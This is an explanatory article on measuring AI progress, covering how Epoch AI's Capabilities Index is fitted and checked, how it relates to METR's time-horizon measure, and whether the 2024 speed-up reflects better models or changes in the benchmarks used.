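ECI has grown well beyond the original data set. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have a published score. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero. It also lowers the maximum score when it knows what share of a benchmark's questions are faulty. For the first version of FrontierMath, it used error rates of 43% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4. If a model was run at several settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark.

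Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, instead of least squares, that gives a range of plausible values for each C, D and α. A model's published ECI is the average of its range. During the fit, the difficulties (D) must add up to zero and the slopes (α) must multiply to one, which sets the scale's zero and unit without relying on a single benchmark. Epoch AI then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

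The new fit also allows for less noise in scores near 0% or 100% than in scores near 50%. The expected noise is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the predicted score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 points, the expected noise at a predicted score of 1.2% is about 2 points, so the difference between 1.2% and 3.6% in the three worlds now has some effect on the fit. The improvement is smaller near 100%, because Epoch AI lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9% before fitting. The accelerating world's 99.998% therefore becomes 99.9%, which is close to the steady world's 99.86%.

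A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. This rule is sensible because it means every capability estimate is based partly on tests of suitable difficulty.

Real benchmarks have very different fitted slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At the frontier's pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI. If a chart stacked the two benchmarks at equal height, progress would look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI.

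Scores are still quite uncertain, even for well-known models. In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of 121 to 130 for the original GPT-4, 145 to 149 for o3 and 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5. The interval for Fable 5 is as wide as nearly half a year of progress at the recent pace. The two models that define the scale have no interval, because Epoch AI measures every other model's uncertainty relative to them. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's ECI can change when new scores are added for other models.

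### What the checks rule out

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with different data and assumptions. In the most direct check on their choice of benchmarks, they dropped some at random. Across 100 random selections, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So no single benchmark or small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend.

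Dropping tests at random can't reveal a bias that all the tests share. Suppose AI companies train more and more on material that resembles public benchmarks, so that scores overstate capability by an extra 0.1 units every year. The true rate would then be 0.45 units a year, but every random selection would still give a result near 0.55, with just as small a spread. Random selection can't reveal a shared gap in coverage either. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a random half of them would lean the same way.

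They tested directly for one shared bias. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one leading AI company had published a result on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies reported, which is two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large or larger (p-values from 0.1 to 0.37), so the gap may be due to chance.

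This makes a very large effect of selective reporting or test-specific training unlikely, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The comparison is also a poor guide to the growth rate, because a single average can't distinguish a constant advantage of 0.12 units, which would leave the slope unchanged, from an advantage that grew every year, which would make it steeper. Companies may also train for whole kinds of task, such as competition mathematics, which would raise scores on both reported and unreported tests. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models seem to be more heavily optimised for benchmarks than closed ones, which would make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

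Ho and colleagues also fitted a clipped line, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. On a clipped line, going from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, but on a logistic curve it takes twice as much. The two fits are too close to show which spacing is right. Ho and colleagues compared only how well the curves fit and gave no growth rate for the clipped line, so their check doesn't show that the trend would still be straight, or still rise by 0.55 units a year, if the clipped line were used.

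The result changed most when Ho and colleagues added scores from before 2023, where their main analysis begins. With around 100 older scores included, the growth rate fell to 0.42 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.46. Either progress was slower before 2023 or the estimates for that period are inaccurate, and there is too little data to tell which. In the longer series, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, although many people found the second less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable.

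Requiring more or fewer scores per model also gave similar results, though requiring fewer produced more outliers. Using other benchmarks as anchors changed little, as expected, because in a fit without a penalty the anchor affects only the scale's zero and unit.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, it took two to three months to detect that the pace had doubled. But when they simulated data without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate. The simulated models had only one kind of capability, so the simulations can't show how the method behaves when different skills improve at different speeds.

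### The tests that connect old and new models

If the scale depends on overlapping tests to connect its parts, faults in those tests matter more than faults in other tests. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of AI falls at a given level of quality. To connect the generations of models, Zhu looked for benchmarks that had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separated the later models. Only ten of the 64 qualified.

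Those ten benchmarks had weaknesses. AI developers had reported 40% of the scores on them, compared with 19% on the others. Zhu could test nine of the ten for changes over time and found that six worked differently for models from different years, even after adjusting for the ceiling. Leaked test questions could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect tests. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the distances between models changed enough to matter. The price of AI at constant quality fell by about 59% a year with all ten linking tests and by about 32% without the six. These figures treat each capability estimate as exact. When Zhu accounted for measurement error using a method chosen in advance, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

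Leaving out the six tests changed the relationship between capability and price. It doesn't show that the overall pace of progress was wrong, because the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten tests and by 1.55 without the six. But it does suggest that ranking models sensibly, a common defense of such indices, is not enough to support a claim that progress is linear. That claim depends on the distances between models, and two scales can rank models almost identically while disagreeing about those distances.

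Most of the outside support for ECI concerns how it ranks models. Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two scales across 504 models, but both rely heavily on Epoch AI's collection of scores. *Messier* (2026) is a more independent comparison that applies a Rasch model to results on individual tasks. This is the simplest kind of item response theory model, in which every task has the same discrimination. Its ranking of 74 models has a correlation of 0.84 with ECI's. ECI's ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of its method, but comparing ranks can't confirm that the gaps between ECI scores are right.

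The newest tests have the opposite problem, because few models have done well on them. Most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a hard test and an extremely hard one produce similar scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Better models will eventually score in the middle of the range, but for now the estimates are weakest for the tests people most want to use to track the most capable models.

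The weight of each benchmark is also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues use one overall score per benchmark, so MMLU's nearly 16,000 questions count as a single observation for each model. Splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves would double its influence without adding any information. ECI includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. These are different tests rather than arbitrary halves, but a series still gains influence with each edition added. Fitting the statistical model to individual questions would avoid the problem, but question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

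### One axis or several

The fit assigns each model a single number for all its skills, which works better than one might expect. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' fit explains on average 81% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 across categories.

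Some of that agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test, so two benchmarks that cover both will agree even if they measure unrelated skills. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged two to twelve. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own figures and notes that benchmarks covering only a short period may disagree more.

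Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for variation in benchmark scores beyond the main dimension. This method finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for the most variation. The first combination gives positive weight to every benchmark listed and covers about half the variation. The second is only borderline significant. Models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics have high values on it. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 has the lowest value.

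The post offers two explanations for the main dimension. One is a "deep" world, where a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, and the other is a "contingent" world, where the skills are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The second dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. In a contingent world, a rising index would partly reflect how developers divide their effort, and it would be a weaker guide to skills that nobody tests.

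A single score meant to cover all skills mostly reflects the skills that developers advertise. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and reports strong correlations among capability tests, but weak or negative ones between capability tests and safety tests. It also identifies three pairs of tests whose overall scores are correlated, even though two separate traits explain the answers to individual questions better than one does.

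An index with one capability score per model can't show that one skill has steadily improved faster than another. Suppose older benchmarks measure knowledge, newer ones measure agent skills, and agent skills improve twice as fast. Models that took both kinds of test then gain twice as many log-odds on the new tests as on the old ones. The fit accounts for this difference with a higher α on the new tests, which puts both skills on the same pace during the overlap. When the old tests drop out, the index therefore continues in a straight line at its old pace, although the skill it now follows is improving twice as fast. The index would still bend if agent skills later sped up or slowed down.

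Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering have a similar restriction. They keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. Epoch AI warns that this scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Parallel lines for mathematics and software over several years are therefore a product of the scaling. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index is still better at mathematics than its other results would suggest.

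The obvious remedy is to estimate several capabilities for each model. A four-axis extension of ECI separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests, and it predicts left-out scores better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the possible model-test combinations have scores, and repeated runs produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. Current frontier models have no scores on the tests that best define the question-answering axis, so their positions on that axis come from the assumptions. With data this sparse, using several axes therefore removes the method's main advantage for studying the pace of progress, that it needs no assumptions about time.

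## Why is progress linear on one index and exponential on another?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models gain a roughly constant number of points a year. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR, grows by a roughly constant factor each year. Progress therefore looks steady on a chart of the index and explosive on a chart of the time horizon, although many of the same models appear on both.

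A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly software ones, would take a skilled person. It then runs the model on them and fits this curve:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is the slope. METR's formula is the logistic formula for benchmark scores, with ln h in place of capability C and ln t in place of difficulty D. When ln h rises linearly, the time horizon rises exponentially.

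### Converting one scale into the other

Ho and colleagues estimated a conversion from models that had both a capability score and a time horizon. They fitted a straight line between C and ln h on about 60% of these models, chosen at random, and kept the rest to check it. The result, with h in minutes, is

h = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that the line accounts for 85% of the variation in ln h. For the original GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives just under four minutes. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it gives three hours.

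Frontier capability, C, rose by 0.55 units a year in the paper's data. Since 3.69 × 0.55 ≈ 2.03 and e^2.03 ≈ 7.6, the horizon multiplies by about 7.6 a year. It doubles each time C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.19 units, which takes about four months. The paper gives the doubling time as five months in its main text and four in a footnote. The formula gives five months only if C rises by 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval for its growth rate.

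The current index gives a similar result. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

So the two charts differ mainly in which steps they treat as equal, and this can have odd consequences. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (August 2026), gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the step between these two releases was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, the step was 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

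### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The comparisons that make sense depend on the type of scale. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009), an article about measuring schools by their pupils' test scores, sets out the standard types, three of which matter here.

| Scale | What the numbers can show | What can change without losing that | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which is higher | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Places in a race |
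| Interval | Also how two differences compare | The zero and the unit | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also how many times larger one is | Only the unit | Length, working time |

Calling a trend linear requires only an interval scale, but saying that something grows by the same percentage every year requires a ratio scale, because percentages depend on where zero is. Working time has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon. The ECI's zero is a convention, so a 10% higher ECI doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable.

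Epoch AI says in its FAQ that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not change linearly with the index.

### The same models on three scales

Suppose the best model improves by one unit of C a year, and each year's model takes a test with α = 1 and a difficulty of 2. The table lists their scores, then three ways of numbering the same five models.

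| Year | Score | C | 2^C − 1 | 16(1 − 2^−C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 73% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 88% | 4 | 15 | 15 |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, but the yearly gain is constant in the first, doubles each year in the second and halves each year in the third.

The scores can't settle which numbering is right if the link function (the assumed curve from capability to score) may change along with the numbers. Take any increasing function g and relabel each model's capability as K = g(C). Working backwards, C = g⁻¹(K), so the formula for the score becomes σ(α(g⁻¹(K) − D)). Every predicted score is exactly what it was before. For example, let K = e^C and write the test's difficulty as B = e^D. Then

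score = K^α / (K^α + B^α)

On this scale, the steady frontier rises exponentially. METR's curve takes the same form, h^β/(h^β + t^β), when written with h and t instead of their logarithms. Both versions predict the same scores for every model on every test, so more scores from more models would not distinguish them.

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, have known this for a long time. In 1975 Frederic Lord replaced a standard ability scale with a cubic function of it and saw no firm basis for preferring the original. Robert Mislevy wrote in 1987 that a good fit from item response theory does not justify claiming more than an order. Ballou quotes both, though he disagrees with part of the argument. *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model* describes the usual test of scale type, which is whether a model still fits after its scale is transformed. The exponential version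 of C passes that test only if the link function doesn't have to stay logistic.

### The assumption that all benchmarks share one curve

Overlapping tests could tell the steady, slowing and accelerating worlds apart, but only because every test in that example had a logistic curve.

Lewis argues against reading trends from the ECI mainly because its fit assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. The fit can only shift each curve along the capability scale and stretch it. On any given benchmark, whether it tests chess, science or software, going from 50% to 73% must therefore take the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis sees little reason to expect that. If the shape can change as benchmarks get harder, the same scores fit a linear trend, an exponential one or one that levels off.

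In the table's accelerating column, going from 10% to 90% takes about 17 units on a test with a difficulty of C = 2 and about 35 on one with C = 3. In the straight column, both take 4.4. Which column is right depends on whether the harder test covers twice as much capability as the easier one, and the choice of curve in the ECI's fit already assumes an answer.

Lewis worries less about replacing the logistic with another curve that all benchmarks share. He expects the broad trend to survive, and reports that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. His expectation seems right for curves that resemble the logistic, such as the clipped line that Ho and colleagues tried. A lopsided curve could change the trend more. If all tests have the same α, the formula with K and B above also gives every test the same shape, except that harder tests stretch the curve instead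 of shifting it. The frontier then rises exponentially without any drift in shape.

Real benchmarks differ in α, so in principle a large set of accurate scores could favour one shape over another. The existing data are too noisy to distinguish even the logistic from the clipped line. Still, scores on most benchmarks roughly follow an S-curve, and an analyst could simulate how far the curves' shapes would have to drift to make a steady trend false. Lewis accepts that his worry would weaken if that took far more drift than the real curves show.

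### Rasch models and Mokken scaling

One response is to use a stricter model, such as a Rasch model, which assumes that every test has the same discrimination. One more unit of capability then multiplies the odds of success on any question by e (about 2.7), so a unit means the same thing on every test. On the ECI, by contrast, ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

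Strict assumptions can also answer the objection that only the order of the models is real. Suppose models W and Y score 30% and 60% on an easy test, and models X and Z score 30% and 60% on a harder one. The improvements from W to X and from Y to Z each exactly offset the extra difficulty, so they are equal in size. This conclusion relies on matching scores and doesn't require a logistic curve.

If all the other pairs of tests give consistent results about which gaps are equal, the data determine an interval scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Measurement theorists call this structure conjoint additivity. Ballou argues that such data contain more than an order, because an arbitrary relabelling would destroy the equal gaps. He adds that a more complicated proof covers tests with different discriminations, so a model like the ECI's could in principle have real intervals too.

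Someone still has to check that the data have that structure, because fitting the model doesn't create it. Ballou doubts that real test data ever meet the conditions exactly. Makers of school tests often discard questions that don't fit their chosen model, so the remaining data fit it better than pupils' knowledge does. Most pairings of an AI model with a benchmark have no score, so there are few chances to check whether different benchmarks agree about the gaps between AI models.

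The same quantity can have more than one proper interval scale. In Ballou's example, a firm rotates 30 workers among 30 machines and records the output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds an additive structure in the data and uses it to place the workers on an interval scale. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's. Three workers who are busy 20%, 40% and 80% of the time are equally spaced on the theorist's scale, but on the engineer's the gaps are 20 and 40 points. Both scales are correct, and the firm has to choose the one that suits its purpose. The ECI and the time horizon are related in nearly the same way.

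Unlike Rasch, Mokken scaling assumes only that more capable models tend to score higher on each test, so the curves can take any rising shape. That assumption is easy to accept for most benchmarks, but it gives an order without distances, which can't show whether progress is linear. Lewis presents the choice between the two methods as a dilemma, because Mokken can use nearly all the data but can't measure speed, while Rasch requires benchmarks with equal discrimination. Even with such benchmarks, Rasch gives equal steps in the log-odds of answering questions correctly, which may not be equal steps in the skill that the questions are supposed to test. The ECI is a compromise that makes weaker assumptions than Rasch but still gets its intervals from a shared curve.

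### The same problem in schools

Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. Nine-year-olds and twelve-year-olds take different mathematics tests, and education officials want to know how much children learn between those ages. *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2025) defines vertical scaling as building one scale for tests at different educational levels so that scores are comparable across grades. Usually, pupils in neighbouring grades answer some of the same questions, and the shared questions link the tests.

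The method works well when its assumptions hold. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a tutorial written with Claude Code, Briggs simulates pupils in grades 3 to 6 who follow a Rasch model. Each grade has a 20-question test that shares ten questions with each neighbouring grade's test. The true gains between successive grades are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units, and the linked tests recover them as 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. In another simulation, a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1925 gives 0.34 for a true gap of 0.8 because it uses different units.

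Nobody knows the true gains of real pupils. Ballou reprints figures from a 1986 paper by Wendy Yen on the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills. The test's publisher first scaled it with item response theory in 1981. In reading and vocabulary, the average score rose by 91 points between grades 1 and 2, by 26 between grades 4 and 5, and by 5 between grades 11 and 12. In mathematical computation, it rose by 186 points between grades 1 and 2 and did not change between grades 11 and 12.

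Older pupils may really learn that much less. But Ballou points out that on such scales, when questions discriminate equally well, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success takes the same gain in ability on a very hard question as on a very easy one. If learning to answer hard questions takes much more knowledge, the scale understates progress at the top. The ECI treats hard and easy benchmarks in the same way, so it may also understate progress at the top. Yen concluded that for educational achievement, "choosing the right scale is not an option".

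Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008), in *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, measured how much the method matters. They built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests by combining three choices, each with two defensible options:

- whether questions could differ in discrimination
- whether to link the tests in separate steps or partly fit them together
- how to estimate each pupil's score from the answers.

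Estimated growth between grades 3 and 5 ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 units a year. The table compares the average scores of neighbouring grades in the same year on three of the eight scales, all of which used the same method to estimate pupils' scores.

| Grades | Equal discrimination, separate linking | Varying discrimination, separate linking | Varying discrimination, partly joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
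| 3 to 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Growth slows on all three, but by very different amounts. The last gain is about a sixth of the first in the middle column and more than a third in the right-hand one. Briggs and Weeks's *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009), a later analysis of Colorado reading tests, likewise found slowing growth on all eight scales. This is some reassurance that the direction of a trend can stay the same across many technical choices. However, all eight scales came from logistic models, so their agreement doesn't show whether growth would also slow with a different kind of curve.

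Measured growth also depends on which questions link one test to the next. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* applied a Rasch model to mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7. Growth looked much larger when the linking questions came from the higher grade's test than when they came from the lower grade's, and mixed sets fell in between. Analysts who link generations of AI models have a similar choice between older and newer benchmarks.

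The psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that psychologists usually assume mental abilities are quantities, with differences that can be measured in equal units, when they ought to test this first. Yen gave an example of why the assumption might fail. A child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another day and the meaning of groups of letters on a third, and it is hard to say how many units apart these achievements are. The step from answering exam questions to running a long software project raises the same difficulty for AI. Checking for conjoint additivity is one way to test the assumption, but with so few overlapping scores, the test would be weak.

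### Why the scales are still useful

Working time still has a plain meaning. If the time horizon doubles from two hours to four, models can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate, at least on tasks like METR's, whether or not the newer model counts as twice as capable. Log-odds also have a plain meaning on any one test, since each added unit multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by the same amount.

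The length of a task depends on who does it, but this affects the exact number of hours in a horizon more than the exponential shape of the trend. If everyone whose times METR used had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long and the doubling time would be the same. If faster workers instead had a larger advantage on longer tasks, so that a task of length t took them t^0.8, the horizon would still grow exponentially, but with a doubling time of about 5.1 months instead of 4.1.

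Lewis suggests instead that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so the exponential shape may come mostly from the tasks. This is plausible if hard tasks consist of several easier ones. If a task at each level contains three from the level below, a task five levels up takes 243 times as long. A model that gains one level a year then has an exponentially growing time horizon, although one could fairly call its progress linear.

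Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon for a similar reason, to put it on an approximately linear scale. That is a sensible way to compare it with the ECI, but a straight line on this scale doesn't show that capability is proportional to the logarithm. Someone deciding whether to hand an AI system a week-long project would find the horizon in hours more useful.

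A scale can also predict well without being the only correct one. Ho and colleagues' index predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks. Among the single benchmarks, GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. Some correlation was to be expected because capability and time horizons both rose over the years, but the index evidently contains information that many individual tests lack.

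An analyst can compare scales by how well they forecast progress. Suppose C rises from 2.10 to 2.65 in a year, which the conversion formula turns into a rise in the horizon from 24 minutes to three hours. Another year of equal progress would bring the horizon to 23 hours if progress is measured in C, but only 5.6 hours if it is measured in minutes. After that year, the analyst can see which forecast was closer. If the scale with the straighter trend keeps giving better forecasts, that is a practical reason to prefer it, even though an exponential curve in minutes would also have given 23 hours.

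A smooth change of scale also can't hide a sudden change of pace. If K = g(C) and g is smooth, then K rises at the rate g′(C) × dC/dt. When the frontier suddenly starts to improve twice as fast, dC/dt doubles but g′(C) doesn't jump, so the slope of K doubles at that moment for any smooth g, whether the trend was straight, curving upwards or levelling off. A sudden bend is therefore better evidence of a real change than a gradual curve, unless the scale itself changes abruptly where one set of tests replaces another.

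## When an index bends upward, is it the models or the tests?

The ECI bent upward in April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out that year, as did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and either could have caused the bend. Anthropic has since found another bend on its own version of the index, which it uses to watch for AI speeding up AI research.

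### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the index. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7.

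The size and date of the bend are less certain than its existence. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, so the bend seems to come too early for them to have caused it.

The fitting method probably explains the early bend. If the frontier jumps and then climbs faster, two lines that have to meet can approximate the jump only by bending before it. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted lines that didn't have to meet, and found a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. If extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

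The speed-up also depends on the starting point. The update begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 and gives a ratio of 2.2, compared with 1.85 in the earlier analysis. In the update's data, the record rose by only 0.3 points in the eleven and a half months from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, so part of the speed-up comes from comparing later progress with an unusually slow year.

### Eight curves on four measures

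A bend in one index could be a quirk of that index. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. The mathematics index combines MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock competition exam, and results from the MathArena project.

Epoch AI fitted eight shapes to each measure: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one bend where the data supported it, and five curves that steepen gradually. The steepest curve was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

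A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch AI ranked the shapes by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each shape to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways. One fills in the days between record models with a straight line, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. To test how robust the rankings were, Epoch AI left out observations and checked whether a different shape then ranked first.

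Three of the four measures sped up. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several gradually steepening curves did nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish a specific growth rate. The time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so its speed-up means that the doubling time became shorter. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best.

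Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the acceleration, because developers began to use more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and written-out reasoning at about the same time. "Reasoning model" is a loose label for all these changes. The three measures on which progress sped up also lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. This makes it easier to improve models through reinforcement learning, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

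Testing each shape on later models guards against overfitting, but it can't detect a change in the tests. If new benchmarks caused the index to bend, that bend would help predict later scores just as well as a bend in capability would. The measures also aren't independent of each other. FrontierMath, for example, is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index.

### How new tests could bend the line

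Gregory Lewis, who argues that the ECI has no firm interval scale, has a rival explanation for the 2024 bend. As reasoning models arrived, benchmark designers began to write tests of reasoning. This shifted the index towards the skills the new models were best at, so their lead looked larger than it would have on the old mix of tests.

The ECI's fit can correct for such a shift. If the newer tests measure a skill that improves twice as fast as the skill in the older ones, the fit can keep the index straight by giving the newer tests twice the discrimination α, as in the earlier example of knowledge and agent skills. But if it gives them only 1.5 times the α, the index rises 2/1.5 = 1.33 times as fast after the switch to the newer tests, even though neither skill has sped up.

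Those values of α are close to Lewis's estimates, in which benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. When he removed the penalty that pulls the fit's estimates towards zero, the ratio rose to about 2. If the fit without the penalty is right, and the penalty's whole effect passes into the capability estimates, the penalty could produce a speed-up of about a third. Epoch AI measured a speed-up of 85%, though its interval extends down to 30%.

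Higher discrimination doesn't by itself show that a bend is false, because designers may have built narrower tests, which the fit is supposed to allow for. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive and claims only that it is consistent with his account. He also concedes that a shift towards reasoning might be appropriate. If the most important abilities depend increasingly on reasoning as models improve, an index that also shifts towards reasoning measures them better than one that doesn't.

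### The join in METR's tasks

Growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024, but Lewis doubts that this is independent support, because METR's task set also joins different kinds of tasks. The shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are mostly Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which are single small steps of software work. Most of the rest are Human-Calibrated Autonomous Software Tasks (HCAST), which are longer and take many steps.

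Longer tasks should separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, for the same reason that marking only the final answer makes a benchmark's curve steeper. If one mistake ruins a ten-step task, raising the success rate on each step from 88% to just over 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 28% to 61%.

Moving from one-step to many-step tasks can also bend the time horizon upward. Suppose a model starts at 50% on a single step and its log-odds on a step rise by one unit every year. Over four years, the longest task it completes half the time grows from 1 step to 2.2, 5.5, 14 and then 38. This horizon multiplies by 2.2 in the first year and by 2.7 in the fourth. On a logarithmic scale that is a speed-up of about a quarter, although the model improves at the same pace throughout. Epoch AI's first analysis found a larger speed-up in METR's data, of 40% in October 2024.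 The bend in this example is also gradual, and real tasks don't divide so neatly into steps.

Lewis's best evidence for the join is that, oddly, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by about 25% if someone edits the data so that the model succeeds on every short task it failed. METR fits one curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths. When success falls slowly with length among the short tasks and quickly among the long ones, that curve comes out too shallow. With perfect results on the short tasks, the curve becomes steeper, fits the long tasks more closely, and passes 50% at a shorter length. Lewis adds that the usual curve predicts too much success on short tasks, and that METR's original paper found a steeper trend when it used HCAST alone.

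So the two kinds of task do seem to discriminate differently. Finding out how much of the 2024 bend this explains would take a fit with separate slopes for SWAA and HCAST. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at another weakness, the uncertainty about how long each task takes people. Allowing for it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring about the human times, but every version would still join tasks that seem to discriminate differently. The check also couldn't rule out that METR's harder tasks had attracted more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

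### Why WeirdML doesn't settle it

All four of Epoch AI's results are compatible with Lewis's account:

| Measure | Faster from 2024? | Join that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Yes | Benchmarks from before 2024 and from 2024 onwards |
| Time horizon, logarithm | Yes | Short SWAA tasks and longer HCAST tasks |
| Mathematics index | Yes | MATH Level 5 and later, harder tests |
| WeirdML | No | None, as it is a single benchmark |

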